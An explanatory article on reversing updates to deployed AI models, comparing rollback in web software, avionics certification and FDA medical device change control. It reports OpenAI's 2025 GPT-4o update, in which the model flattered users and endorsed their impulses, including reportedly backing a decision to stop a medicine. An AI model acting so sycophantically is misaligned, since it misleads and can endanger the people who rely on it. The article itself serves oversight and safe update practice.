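# Reversing updates to deployed AI models: rollback, verification and the difference from ordinary software

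## What it means to update a deployed system and to go back

Rollback means returning a deployed system to an earlier release. A release is an identified version of software, or of an AI model, delivered for use. Software engineers roll back routinely. In industries where a software fault can kill people, such as aviation, medical devices and railways, written standards govern how a maker identifies, checks, loads and replaces each release. Those standards developed around ordinary program code, which engineers can restore exactly to an earlier version.

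Developers also update AI models, mostly by changing the weights, the numbers inside a model that are set during training and determine its behaviour. A developer who has kept the old weights can put them back into service, but it is much less clear whether doing so also reverses everything else that changed in the meantime.

### An update of ordinary software, from request to rollback

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers leave a note for the courier, and somebody files a change request. Under guidance from the US standards institute NIST, which the Missouri Office of Administration summarises for its own agencies, staff review a proposed change, analyse its effect on security, test it and approve it before it takes effect. A programmer writes the code, and a build system turns it into a program file. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's handbook on reliability, says builds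 should be reproducible, meaning that the same source code and other inputs should give the same output every time.

The team then verifies the release, checking by review, analysis or test that it meets its specified requirements. This includes regression testing, in which the team repeats earlier tests after the change to find out what it broke. For example, the checkout page might no longer accept postcodes. Verification has to be more rigorous when a failure would be more severe. Safety standards express the required rigour as a grade called the integrity level, and a courier note would get the lowest grade. Railway engineers call this grade a safety integrity level (SIL), avionics engineers call it a software level, and makers of medical software call it a safety class.

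The team gives the release a version number and files its baseline, a recorded and controlled set of items (code, data, documents) from which it can reproduce the release. Old baselines make a later rollback possible. STIG Viewer's *Retention of Previous Configurations*, a copy of one control from NIST's security catalogue, lists what an organisation should keep for that purpose, including hardware, firmware, configuration files and documentation as well as the program itself.

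Installing a release everywhere at once would expose every customer to any faults the tests missed. Google's engineers prefer to send a small share of traffic to the new version and compare it with the old one, which they call canarying. In their example, a new release fails 20 per cent of the requests it receives, but it receives only 5 per cent of traffic, so only 1 per cent of all requests fail. An error rate that small is easy to overlook in the total, so Google recommends monitoring errors separately for each version.

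If the courier notes do start crashing the checkout, the shop restores the old program. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, writes that when teams at Google find or reasonably suspect an error in a new release, they usually roll back before investigating. He also advises teams that have not rolled back for a few weeks to roll back a healthy release, so that they discover any problems with the rollback process when there is no emergency.

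### Why even code does not always go back cleanly

Engineers call a program deterministic if the same input, from the same starting state, always produces the same output. Much of the confidence in rollback comes from this property. The restored file is bit for bit identical to the earlier version, so the results of the tests it passed last month still apply.

But the "starting state" also includes the program's stored data, the other programs it exchanges messages with and the hardware it runs on, and restoring the program's file restores none of these. The standard example is a changed database format. The courier note needs a new column in the shop's database. If the new release fails after the team has added that column, the old program has to run with a database it was not written for and that nobody has tested it with. An update that deletes a column does more damage. Redeploying the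 old version cannot repair that, according to the tutorial site Real Python, because the data it needs is gone. A script can recreate the column but not its contents. To restore those, the team needs a backup, as Redgate's *Implementing a roll back strategy* warns.

Hilton's remedy is to split the update. If the running version is v, the team first releases v+1, which behaves exactly like v except that it can handle the new column. The team then changes the database and finally releases v+2, which contains the courier notes. If v+2 fails, the team can go back to v+1 without changing the database. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes the same technique and its limit. A team can undo either step while it is the latest one, but once v+2 has written data in the new format, returning to v is no longer safe. For this reason, Amazon usually waits a few days between the two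 steps.

An update can also cause failures when no stored data is involved. In another of the AWS examples, servers send each other a signal every five seconds to show that they are running, and an update lengthens the interval to ten. Servers still on the old version receive no signal for more than five seconds, treat the other servers as down and close the connection. Changing this one number is therefore unsafe both when deploying the update and when rolling it back. Amazon tests for such problems in a copy of the production environment. It upgrades about half the servers, then the rest, and then returns them all to the old version, with realistic traffic running throughout.

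### An update of a model

A model update usually begins with fine-tuning, further training of an already trained model, which changes its weights. The developer saves the result as a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one moment. Some developers instead train an adapter, a small set of added weights that carries the change and is stored apart from the base model. The developer then evaluates the new version and, if satisfied, serves it, which means loading it onto the machines that answer users.

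OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such update, to the GPT-4o model then used in ChatGPT, from training to rollback. OpenAI fine-tuned the model on example answers and then with reinforcement learning, which rates the model's answers and makes highly rated ones more likely. It tested the updated model with automated evaluations, hands-on use by staff, safety checks and a trial with a small number of users. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with each user's message, to limit the harm. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, a process that took around 24 hours.

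Up to a point, this procedure is the same as the shop's, but a model update is harder to review than a code change. A code reviewer can read the lines that changed. Fine-tuning can make small changes to a vast number of weights, and nobody can tell from those changes what the model will now do, so verification relies almost entirely on tests of behaviour. Those tests mostly produce averages, and a better average can hide negative flips, which are cases that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong.

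Developers sometimes release an update even though its average scores are worse. In October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the version of 29 October made more factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI published these results on the day of the update. Whether a release has failed depends on what the developer required of it, so a drop on some measures is not enough to decide.

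Version control also has to cover more for a model than for a program. The Australian Government's *Statement 7*, part of a technical standard for public agencies that use AI, extends it to the model, the training and operating data, the training algorithm and the hyperparameters (the settings that control training). It recommends storing enough information to return the whole system to an earlier state.

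### What "reversible" can mean

Reversing an update can mean restoring the old file, restoring the old behaviour, or undoing the effects of the interim version. People often talk as if these always happened together.

An update to a phone's calendar app might make it compress appointments before saving them, a change AWS uses to illustrate a failed rollback. The update might also have a bug that emails every guest to say the meeting has moved by an hour. If the owner then reinstalls last month's version, the old file is restored exactly, but the app doesn't behave as it did before. It shows an empty week because it cannot decompress the appointments that the new version saved. The guests also still have the emails, and one of them may already have rebooked a train.

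The same gaps exist in AI systems. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026) describes a language model that draws on a separate, versioned store of documents. It distinguishes restoring an older set of stored files from what it calls behavioural rollback, which also requires unchanged weights, the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the pieces a model processes), the same settings for choosing each next piece, and deterministic execution. Deterministic execution is hard to achieve because identical weights can give different outputs on different runs or machines.

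The system's surroundings may also have changed. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment on embodied agents, which are AI systems that act through a body such as a robot's. After an upgrade, the experimenters introduced disturbances, including noisy sensors and delayed motors, and let the control system return the agent to its previous version. About 80 per cent of the rollback attempts succeeded, but the agents, now running the previous version under changed conditions, recovered only part of their earlier success at their tasks.

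The effects of an update are hardest to undo when the system acts on the world. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) discusses agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools, and concedes that rollback restores an agent's configuration but cannot undo some of its external actions. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test a real agent, but this point hardly needs a test. A chatbot that only talks can also have effects that restoring an earlier model does not undo. During the GPT-4o episode, one person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae.

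### Who holds the old version

Nobody can roll back to a version that nobody kept, and who has it depends on how the model reaches its users.

Some models are built into devices, such as medical scanners or spacecraft. The device may store a spare copy, but the manufacturer or operator holds the dependable one and has to get it back onto the device. Under SPARTA, a catalogue of security requirements for spacecraft, operators should keep at least two previous versions of all spacecraft software on the ground, together with the means to restore them, because there are few other ways to recover a craft in orbit. Keeping old releases also creates a risk of downgrade attacks, in which an intruder forces a system back to an older release to exploit a flaw that has since been fixed. A US medical device manufacturer may need to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration before changing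 a model, unless the agency has authorised a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with the device, which lets the manufacturer make the changes it describes without a new submission.

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it over a network. The provider holds every version and decides which one users get. ChatGPT's users received the sycophantic GPT-4o automatically and had no way to remove it. Programmers who build on hosted models have somewhat more choice, because some providers keep several dated snapshots available at once. *Timing is Everything* (2026) gives OpenAI's "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" as an example. Programmers can stay on such a snapshot for as long as the provider offers it.

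Anyone can download, copy and change the weights of an open-weight model. Everyone who downloads a release has their own copy, whether the release is good or bad. The developer can publish a correction or recommend an older release, but cannot make anyone switch. The developer has even less control over derived models, which other people make by fine-tuning, merging or compressing the original, or by training on its outputs.

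### Rollback, withdrawal and forward repair

An operator can deal with a bad release without restoring an earlier one. Withdrawal means taking the release out of use, whether or not an earlier one replaces it. Forward repair, which engineers also call rolling forward, means issuing a corrected new version.

Rollback is the natural choice when a good earlier version exists and still fits the data and the systems around it, and nobody yet knows what went wrong. Hilton argues against forward repair in that situation mainly because programmers who write a fix while users are seeing errors and managers are demanding a date will make mistakes, and their release will have had less testing than the one it replaces. At Google, such hasty fixes have repeatedly failed to cure the fault or made matters worse.

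Forward repair makes more sense when the update can't be rolled back, as with the deleted column, or when the old release contains a security hole that the update fixed. In its guidance on database releases, Goldman Sachs also considers it suitable for teams that test well and release quickly, if users can tolerate the bug until it is fixed.

Developers withdraw a model when the earlier release has the same fault or there is no earlier release. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) treat withdrawal as the most extreme of a range of measures for dangerous AI models. Before removing a model from the market, a developer can block particular users, limit how often they query the model, switch off features or prohibit certain uses. They advise developers to arrange fallbacks in advance for customers who depend on the model. These measures all require the developer to control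 access, and they call such restrictions largely unenforceable for openly released models.

The value of being able to roll back also depends on how serious a mistake is. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, studied prediction models that become less accurate as new data drifts away from their training data. The usual response is to retrain, a kind of forward repair. They added the options of alerting a human while the current model keeps running and of rolling back when a retrained model does worse than its predecessor, which can happen when the apparent drift was really corrupted data. Contrary to their expectations, this policy did not do best everywhere. When retraining cost no more than a single wrong prediction, removing the trial stage for new models, and rollback along with it, improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams. At higher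 retraining costs, the policy beat three simpler ones (retraining whenever a detector signals drift, retraining periodically, and doing nothing) on four streams, each within a limited range of costs. However, the experiments assigned the same cost to every wrong prediction, which an airline or a hospital could not do.

An operator can combine these responses, as OpenAI did when it changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began the rollback on Monday. Operators can also decide some cases in advance. The Australian Government's *Statement 36* recommends that agencies define certain critical failures and have the system return automatically to its last stable version when one occurs. For any other failure, a person has to analyse the problem and decide what to do.

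## Rollback and verification in avionics standards

An airline that wants to return to an older version of an aircraft's flight-control software must follow the same procedure as for installing a newer one. The software is part of the aircraft's approved design, and mechanics may load only a version approved for that particular aircraft.

Much of that procedure rests on DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in December 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published the equivalent ED-12C, *Software considerations in airborne systems and equipment certification* (2012), a month later, and still listed it as the latest edition in its 2026 catalogue. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept the standard as a way to show that software meets their safety rules. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance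 Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) and EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) explain how to use it. The two texts are closely matched, and both are numbered 20-115D. Neither text is mandatory. A developer may propose another method, but EASA will approve it only if it gives an equivalent level of safety.

### How DO-178C assures a release

Before anyone writes code, safety engineers work out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed, and the severity of that outcome sets the software level. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, for example by preventing the aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely. Level B is for hazardous failures, Level C for major ones, Level D for minor ones and Level E for those with no effect on safety.

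DO-178C lists objectives for each software level, and EASA expects the developer to meet all of them and to produce the evidence. Lower levels require less. At Level D, for instance, the approved design data does not include the source code or the design description.

Much of the evidence consists of links between documents. Developers break each system requirement down into software requirements, link those to the code that implements them, and link both to tests. An engineer can then trace a line of code to the reason for it, or a requirement to the tests that check it. At the higher levels, developers also measure how much of the code's structure the tests exercise. Suppose a program opens a valve if the aircraft is on the ground and the engines are off. At Level A, the tests have to show that each condition can change the result on its own.

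DO-178C also covers the storage of releases. Its table of contents, reproduced in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), includes sections on baselines, change control, archiving and retrieval, and the control of software loads. The developer keeps an inventory of everything that makes up the software product, and a second inventory of the tools and equipment used to build and test it, so that somebody can reproduce that environment later.

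Under the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), an FAA engineer confirms before an official test that the developer archives and retrieves its data according to the approved plan. An FAA inspector then verifies that the developer took the right files from its library, followed the approved build instructions and loaded software with the correct part number.

The archived tools matter when an old release needs a correction. The FAA and EASA let a developer modify older software under the edition of DO-178 that applied when the software was first approved. One condition is that the developer has maintained the original plans, processes and environment and can still use them. A developer who kept only the program file could reload it but could not correct it under the earlier edition.

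### Loading software onto an aircraft

Mechanics once had to remove a computer from the aircraft to change its software. They can now load many programs with the computer in place, from a laptop, a memory card or an onboard server, and some aircraft accept loads over a wireless link. Engineers call this field-loadable software. It can consist of program code or data, according to an earlier edition of the same FAA order, *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017).

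Section 2.5.5 of DO-178C covers field loading, but its wording applies only to equipment that is still installed. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Field Loadable Software (FLS) Outside of Installed Environment* (2020) recommends applying the section to any load made away from the production site, such as on a hangar bench or in a spares store. The forum is a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, and its papers are not official guidance. The recommendation is sensible because a mechanic can load the wrong file as easily on a bench as in a cockpit.

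The 20-115D texts add three safeguards to that section. Developers should protect the software against corruption and partial loading, with rigour that matches its software level. Mechanics should be able to check the part number after loading. The equipment should prevent anyone from accidentally starting a load during flight or, in EASA's wording, during cruise or any other safety-critical phase.

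EASA's proposed memorandum *Software Aspects of Certification* (2011) had earlier described the whole procedure in much more detail. Suppose an airline is updating two computers that control cabin pressure, each able to take over from the other. The procedure would run as follows.

The developer first tests the software on the type of computer that will run it. A program that passes its tests on a desktop may run too slowly on the aircraft's processor or exceed its memory, so EASA wanted evidence about the software and hardware together.

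The developer and the airline must then make sure that what they install is what the authorities approved. They compare the software and hardware part numbers, the aircraft's model and, where it matters, its serial number with the approved combination. Two aircraft of the same model can need different software if one has been modified.

The next step is to check that the file arrived intact. EASA's example is a cyclic redundancy check, or CRC. The developer calculates a short number from all the bits in the file and sends it with the file. The receiving computer repeats the calculation, and a different result means that something changed in transit. Some CRC methods miss more errors than others, so EASA wanted the developer to choose one suited to the software level. Because the check covers the whole transfer, the authorities often do not need to examine the loading device. If there is no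 such check, the developer has to provide another way to verify every load, such as an installation test.

A bit-by-bit comparison of two files catches every change, including the rare ones that a CRC misses. Under the FAA's 2017 order, a company that wanted to sell a copy of approved software without a licence from the original developer had to show that its design was identical. A bit-by-bit match could support that claim, but the FAA also wanted access to the requirements, source code and other design data. One reason was that someone has to keep the software safe in service, and a matching file would not give the company the information to do that.

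The load might also succeed on one of the two pressure computers and fail on the other. EASA wanted the developer to decide beforehand whether the two could run different versions, what to do after a partly successful load, and whether the aircraft could fly in that condition.

The installation instructions also have to tell mechanics what to do when a load fails. Mechanics check the part number before and after the work and record it in the maintenance log. If they cannot verify the load, because the CRC fails or the part number is wrong, they should treat the system as not working, and the airline should not dispatch the aircraft. The FAA's order had the same rule, but it let airlines switch off the affected unit and fly without it if their list of equipment that may be out of action during a flight allowed this.

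Every later change to the software needs a change impact analysis, in which the developer works out how the change could affect safety and whether to classify it as major or minor.

### Which of these rules still apply

EASA first issued the final memorandum in August 2011, according to the change log in *Software Aspects of Certification* (2013), a proposed second issue. EASA's *Certification Memoranda Overview* (2024) lists a revision dated March 2012. The December 2025 revision of that list, *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda*, marks the memorandum as superseded by the 2017 decision that introduced AMC 20-115D. The FAA's order contained an almost identical chapter, which the agency deleted in 2018. The FAA explained that the topics of the deleted chapters were either covered by newer guidance or had been removed.

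The current texts are much shorter. The field-loading paragraphs of both 20-115D documents keep the protection against corrupted loads, the part-number check and the block on accidental loading, but omit the detailed rules on mixed versions, failed loads and dispatch. The documents still cover change impact analysis in the part about modifying software that the authorities approved under earlier editions of DO-178, where the developer has to establish how far the changes extend, what they affect and which verification to carry out.

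The older guidelines still describe careful practice usefully, and the FAA now covers some of the same topics in its guidance for airlines and repair stations. The draft of that guidance, *Software Management During Aircraft Maintenance* (2022), became an active circular of the same name (2023). Under the draft, mechanics should check after every load that the aircraft has the correct software. The FAA considers this especially important for spare units that a workshop has loaded in advance, because nobody can be sure which aircraft they will end up in. It also recommends repeating the check periodically as part of normal maintenance.

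### Going back means installing an approved part

None of these field-loading rules requires a rollback procedure. EASA's 2011 guidelines cover approval, installation and maintenance but include no step for restoring the previous version, and the same was true of the FAA's parallel chapter. The field-loading paragraphs of the 20-115D texts have no such step either. DO-178C has sections on archiving, retrieval and load control, but its table of contents lists none on rollback. The railway standards, by contrast, contain an explicit rollback clause.

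Under the older guidelines, the safe response to a failed load is to keep the aircraft on the ground. The airline may then decide to reload the earlier version, but in regulatory terms it is installing a part. According to the FAA's draft circular, software in an installed aircraft system counts as an aircraft part in almost all cases and needs the same records as any other part. ARINC's industry guidance, *Guidance for the Management of Field Loadable Software* (2022), also treats such software as separate airplane parts that airlines must manage independently of the hardware. *Software Configuration Management* (2022), from the Australian regulator CASA, uses the term "loadable software aircraft part".

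An airline that wants to go back to an older software part therefore needs an approved document that tells its mechanics to install it. This is usually a service bulletin, in which the design approval holder describes a modification. If the file arrives electronically, the airline checks its digital signature to confirm that it is genuine and unaltered. Authorised staff load the file, verify the result and enter the work in the aircraft's maintenance record, citing the document they followed. Airlines have reversed an update this way, as with the A320 flight-control software in 2025.

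Rolling back avionics software is slower than redirecting web traffic to an old server, because mechanics have to load the software onto every affected aircraft and check it. The rules don't favour new versions over old ones. Mechanics compare the installed software with the approved configuration for that aircraft, which may not be the latest release. The FAA notes that an aircraft may need a different revision from the one the equipment manufacturer specifies.

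An older release can also stop being part of the approved configuration. If the airline has since fitted a new model of pressure computer, the old software may be untested on it. A regulator may also have required a newer version through an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition. The old file would still be in the archive, but the airline could not legally fly with it.

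If the old release still fits, the airline can rely on the developer's earlier verification. EASA and the FAA apply similar reasoning when a developer reuses older approved software unchanged. The original approval can serve as the basis for the new installation if the software's level and service history are acceptable. The developer must first review that history and plan how to resolve any known faults that could affect safety.

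### Software that an airline may change itself

Airlines may change some software, called user-modifiable software, without asking the authorities each time. An airline might do this to adapt a display or a report to its own routines. EASA's 2011 guidelines allowed such changes only within limits that the developer had set and the authorities had accepted. A change could not affect safety margins, the crew's workload, the aircraft's operational capabilities or any other software. If it did, the software lost its user-modifiable status and the change needed design approval.

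EASA also wanted a barrier between the part that the airline could change and the rest of the system. A software barrier had to meet the highest software level in the system and could not depend on the airline doing anything correctly. These details lapsed with the memorandum, but under AMC 20-115D, developers should still build the modifiable part to at least the software level assigned to it.

The old guidelines warned that certain combinations of trims, adjustable values that tune how a system behaves, could be unsafe even if an airline had tested each trim across its whole range and found no fault. Testing every combination is usually impossible, so EASA generally expected developers to verify specific sets of values and airlines to use only those sets.

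### What changes when the software is a trained model

The weights of an AI model resemble those trims, except that there may be millions or billions of them and training sets them all together. The avionics rules were not designed for this. DO-178C has supplements on mathematical proof, object-oriented programming and model-based development, but the "model" in model-based development is a formal description of a design, not a machine-learning model. EASA has proposed rules for AI in NPA 2025-07 and plans a second proposal. NPA 2025-07 is a notice of proposed amendment, a consultation draft that imposes no obligations by itself. EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE have worked on a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324.

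The existing loading rules could work well for a model whose weights no longer change. Field-loadable software can consist of data, so a set of weights can have a part number, a CRC and a place in the archive. Mechanics could restore an earlier set as exactly as any other file. Testing software and hardware together would also help, because a model's outputs can vary from one machine to another. An approval that names the processor and supporting software as well as the weights makes such differences less likely.

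The hard part is producing the evidence that should exist before anyone loads the file. A developer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it, but usually cannot trace it to particular weights. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise also helps little. The program that runs a neural network, the most common kind of trained model, consists largely of multiplications and additions, so a few inputs may exercise nearly all of its code without showing how the model behaves on others.

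Retraining a model can require more repeated verification than correcting ordinary code. For ordinary code, a change impact analysis can often show that a correction to the valve program does not affect the display program, so the developer need not repeat every test. Retraining may alter every weight in a model, and it can cause negative flips, which are errors on inputs that the old model handled correctly. Unless the developer can show that the effects are confined to certain inputs, the cautious course is to verify the whole model again. Restoring the earlier weights would avoid most of that work if the aircraft still had the hardware and software with which the developer verified them.

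A model that kept learning in service would not fit the procedure. Its weights would change without anyone loading a new part, so the part number would no longer identify what was running. Each aircraft could end up with its own version, which nobody had tested or archived. Treating the learning as a user modification would not solve this, except perhaps for functions with no bearing on safety, because the developer would have to guarantee in advance that no change could affect safety margins or the crew's workload. An airline could still restore the last approved weights if it had kept them separately, but the approval would not cover anything the model had learned since.

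## Rollback and change control in medical device rules

A company that changes medical software it has released must follow two kinds of rules. IEC 62304, an international standard, covers how the company develops, releases and maintains the software. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decide which changes need their permission. Both kinds of rules allow a company to return to an earlier release, but they mostly control new ones.

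### What IEC 62304 requires

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in 2006 and amended it in 2015. Regulators in the US, the UK and the EU recognise it, according to Daniel Mannion, a consultant on medical device rules.

Companies first assign their software to a safety class based on the harm its failure could cause. Class A is for software that cannot cause injury, Class B for software that could cause a non-serious injury, and Class C for software that could cause serious injury or death. When choosing a class, companies must assume that the software will fail, however unlikely that is. They may take into account protection outside the software, such as a mechanical valve that prevents an infusion pump from giving an overdose.

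A company releasing version 3.2 of a pump's software, for example, first completes the verification, lists the known faults, and archives the software with its documentation. If the software is Class B or C, the company also records how it built the release and with which tools.

A hospital then reports that version 3.2 rounds some doses wrongly. The standard's clause headings, listed by the German consultancy Johner Institute, show that the company has to write a problem report, investigate, inform the people affected and put the correction through change control. It also has to work out which development steps and tests to repeat, then check that the new release has solved the problem and look for trends across all its problem reports.

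Rollback does not appear in any of the headings, and the company does not need to prepare a rollback procedure in advance. The closest duties are to archive releases and keep records of them, so that the company can identify an old version and, for Classes B and C, reproduce it. If version 3.1 rounded doses correctly, the company could return hospitals to it. That would be another controlled change, and the company would have to check that 3.1 still worked with the pumps' current hardware and settings.

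A revised edition of IEC 62304 is not close to publication. The IEC abandoned one attempt, and a new draft in 2025 drew almost 1,500 comments. In July 2026 the Johner Institute expected another committee draft within weeks, a final draft in 2028 at the earliest and publication perhaps in 2029. Critical Software, an engineering company, puts the start of the final-draft stage in May 2026 and publication in 2027. The Johner Institute's dates are more plausible because it describes what the working group still has to do. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), updated in October, treats the text as a draft that companies cannot yet use in place of the published edition. The draft would replace the three classes with two levels of rigour, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025).

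### Why retraining strains the approval system

In the US, a company must generally make a new submission to the FDA when a change affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out this rule and explains how companies can plan changes in advance to avoid a new submission for each one.

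Correcting a spelling mistake on a screen doesn't need a submission. Retraining a model is much more likely to need one, because negative flips could make the device less safe for some patients. A company that retrained every three months could need four submissions a year.

Many companies avoid the problem by not updating their models. According to *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for supervising medical AI after it goes on sale, companies generally lock their models once a regulator has authorised them. A locked model can become less accurate as patients, equipment and clinical practice change.

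European companies often do the same because of the paperwork and cost, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*. An update may count as a significant change under the Medical Device Regulation and as a substantial modification under the AI Act. Either can require a new conformity assessment, the examination a device must pass before sale. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the two terms don't correspond exactly. The AI Act exempts changes that the company defined and documented at the first assessment, but does not specify how detailed the definition must be. The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation would add a similar exemption. It would help only with changes that a company can foresee, and these are often hard to foresee for new kinds of AI.

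### How an FDA change plan works

The American exemption is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A company submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both. The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Plans are optional, as FDA staff stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025).

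A plan begins with a description of modifications, a short list of specific changes that the company can test. A company might propose to improve accuracy by retraining on more data of the same kind, to accept images from another make of scanner, or to adapt the model to a subgroup of the patients it already covers. The changes must not alter the device's intended use.

The company also states whether people or software will make each change, and whether every hospital will get the same version. Local versions would complicate a rollback, because the company would have to keep a separate previous version for each hospital. The FDA is willing to consider changes that software makes automatically, but by November 2024 it had not authorised any AI device that adapts in use, according to Healthcare Dive.

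Next comes the modification protocol, in which the company explains how it will make and test the changes. It has four components:

- **Data management** covers how the company will collect and label new data, and how it will keep the test data away from the people developing the model. The FDA also asks what will prevent developers from gradually learning about a test set that they use several times.
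- **Retraining** covers which parts of the model may change, why, and what will prompt the company to retrain it.
- **Performance evaluation** covers the tests, the statistical methods and the acceptance criteria, which the company fixes in advance.
- **Update procedures** cover how the company will install the new version, inform users, revise the labelling and monitor the device afterwards.

The FDA wants companies to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If the rules allowed each update to be one percentage point worse than the last at finding tumours, five updates in a row could pass and leave the device five points worse than the original. Only a comparison with the original would show the full drop.

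The last part is the impact assessment. The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, comparing the changed device with the unmodified one. It then considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is.

One company has used such a plan to update Fibresolve, which helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the plan required the retrained model to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease who are correctly identified) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease who are correctly ruled out). The company kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. Before deployment, it also had to confirm that the model was not inferior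 to the previous version in subgroups of patients.

### Whether a company needs a rollback plan

An appendix to the FDA's guidance lists example questions for companies to consider. The last question about monitoring is whether there will be "criteria and/or a plan to roll-back an update" so that devices return to a previous version, "if applicable". The FDA adds that the list is not exhaustive and that some questions will not apply to every device. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) words this more strongly, summarising the guidance as meaning that update procedures should outline monitoring, including "triggers, frequency, and rollback plans".

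The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, and the word "should" in it means that something is recommended, so a rollback plan is only a suggestion.

The position changes once the FDA has authorised a PCCP that contains a rollback plan. For example, a company that has undertaken to restore the old model if sensitivity falls below 88 per cent departs from the plan if it leaves the new model running at 80 per cent. In the FDA's view, such departures generally make a device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal categories that allow the agency to seek the device's seizure or a court order.

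Restoring an old version is itself a change to the device. If the plan leaves rollback out, the company would probably have to assess that change under the ordinary rules on changes while hospitals waited for a solution, in addition to meeting any duties under the recall rules. After any rollback, the company would also have to restore the earlier label, because the FDA may treat a device as misbranded if its label describes an update that the device does not have.

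### An X-ray classifier from retraining to rollback

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its manufacturer has validated it only for certain X-ray machines and wants to retrain it to raise its sensitivity and support new machines.

The FDA gives no figures, so suppose the company tests the retrained model on 500 X-rays from a new machine, all showing misplaced tubes. It calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of misplaced tubes the model finds, a range that allows for chance in the choice of test images. Under the plan, the lower end of that range must be at least 88 per cent. The plan also sets a minimum specificity, because a model that flagged every X-ray would find every misplaced tube without distinguishing them from correctly placed ones.

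The retrained model flags 450 of the 500 X-rays, or 90 per cent, but the confidence interval runs from about 87.4 to 92.6 per cent, so the model fails. The FDA expects the plan to state that the company will record such a failure and not release the change. The company may repeat the test if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as image files damaged during copying. Lowering the threshold to 87 per cent would generally require a new submission, because it would change the authorised plan.

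The company could still release the model for the older machines if the plan treats the two changes separately and the model meets the criteria on those machines. For the new machine, the company collects more training images and trains a second model. Testing it on new images is safest, because a company that tried ten models on the same 500 X-rays might find one that passed by luck. The second model flags 465 of 500 new X-rays, or 93 per cent, with a confidence interval from about 90.8 to 95.2 per cent. It passes, and the company releases it.

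Suppose the software begins to miss more misplaced tubes. Radiologists still read the X-rays, so the company can compare their findings with the software's flags if hospitals share the data. Its plan might call for an investigation if sensitivity falls below 88 per cent in any month. But if there are only 40 misplaced tubes in a month, a model whose true sensitivity is still 93 per cent will fall below 88 per cent by chance about one month in seven. If the company waited for more cases, it would have fewer false alarms but take longer to notice a real decline.

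Once it has confirmed the decline, the company has to find out whether the old model would do better. A rollback should help if the retraining caused the errors, but if the hospital has changed the exposure settings on its machines, the old model may miss just as many tubes. Running both models on the recent X-rays would show whether the old one misses fewer.

The old model also has not been validated for the new machines. Hospitals that have only those machines would have to stop using the software until the company released a correction, so the rollback would amount to a withdrawal for them.

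Some patients' X-rays may meanwhile have waited too long in the queue. The FDA asks companies whether they will rerun earlier patient data on an updated model and report any clinically meaningful differences. Doing the same after a rollback would help identify patients who need another examination.

### The dispute over approving changes in advance

Supporters of these plans argue that models can improve within limits the regulator has already examined. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that improvements to surgical AI could otherwise reach patients late. Under a plan, the company also commits to its acceptance criteria before seeing the results, which makes a poor result harder to explain away.

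The main objection to change control plans is that their tests may not reflect how hospitals will later use the device. *AEGIS* argues that current frameworks provide no systematic way to respond when a model's performance drifts. The FDA's database of adverse events misses gradual deterioration because companies don't have to report it. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) adds that the guidance does not specify how to measure safety and effectiveness over time.

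The evidence behind the original devices can also be thin. A team at MIT found registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, for only 34 of the AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025, or 2.5 per cent. Only three devices had been tested for their effect on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. A new version can therefore match the previous one on every test even if no one knows whether either version helps patients.

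Supporters can reply that monitoring is part of the plan. The FDA asks how often companies will check for changes in performance, how they will detect problems in patient subgroups, and how they will track diagnostic errors that do not qualify as adverse events. The last question addresses the gap *AEGIS* identifies. The agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices also discusses monitoring for data drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*.

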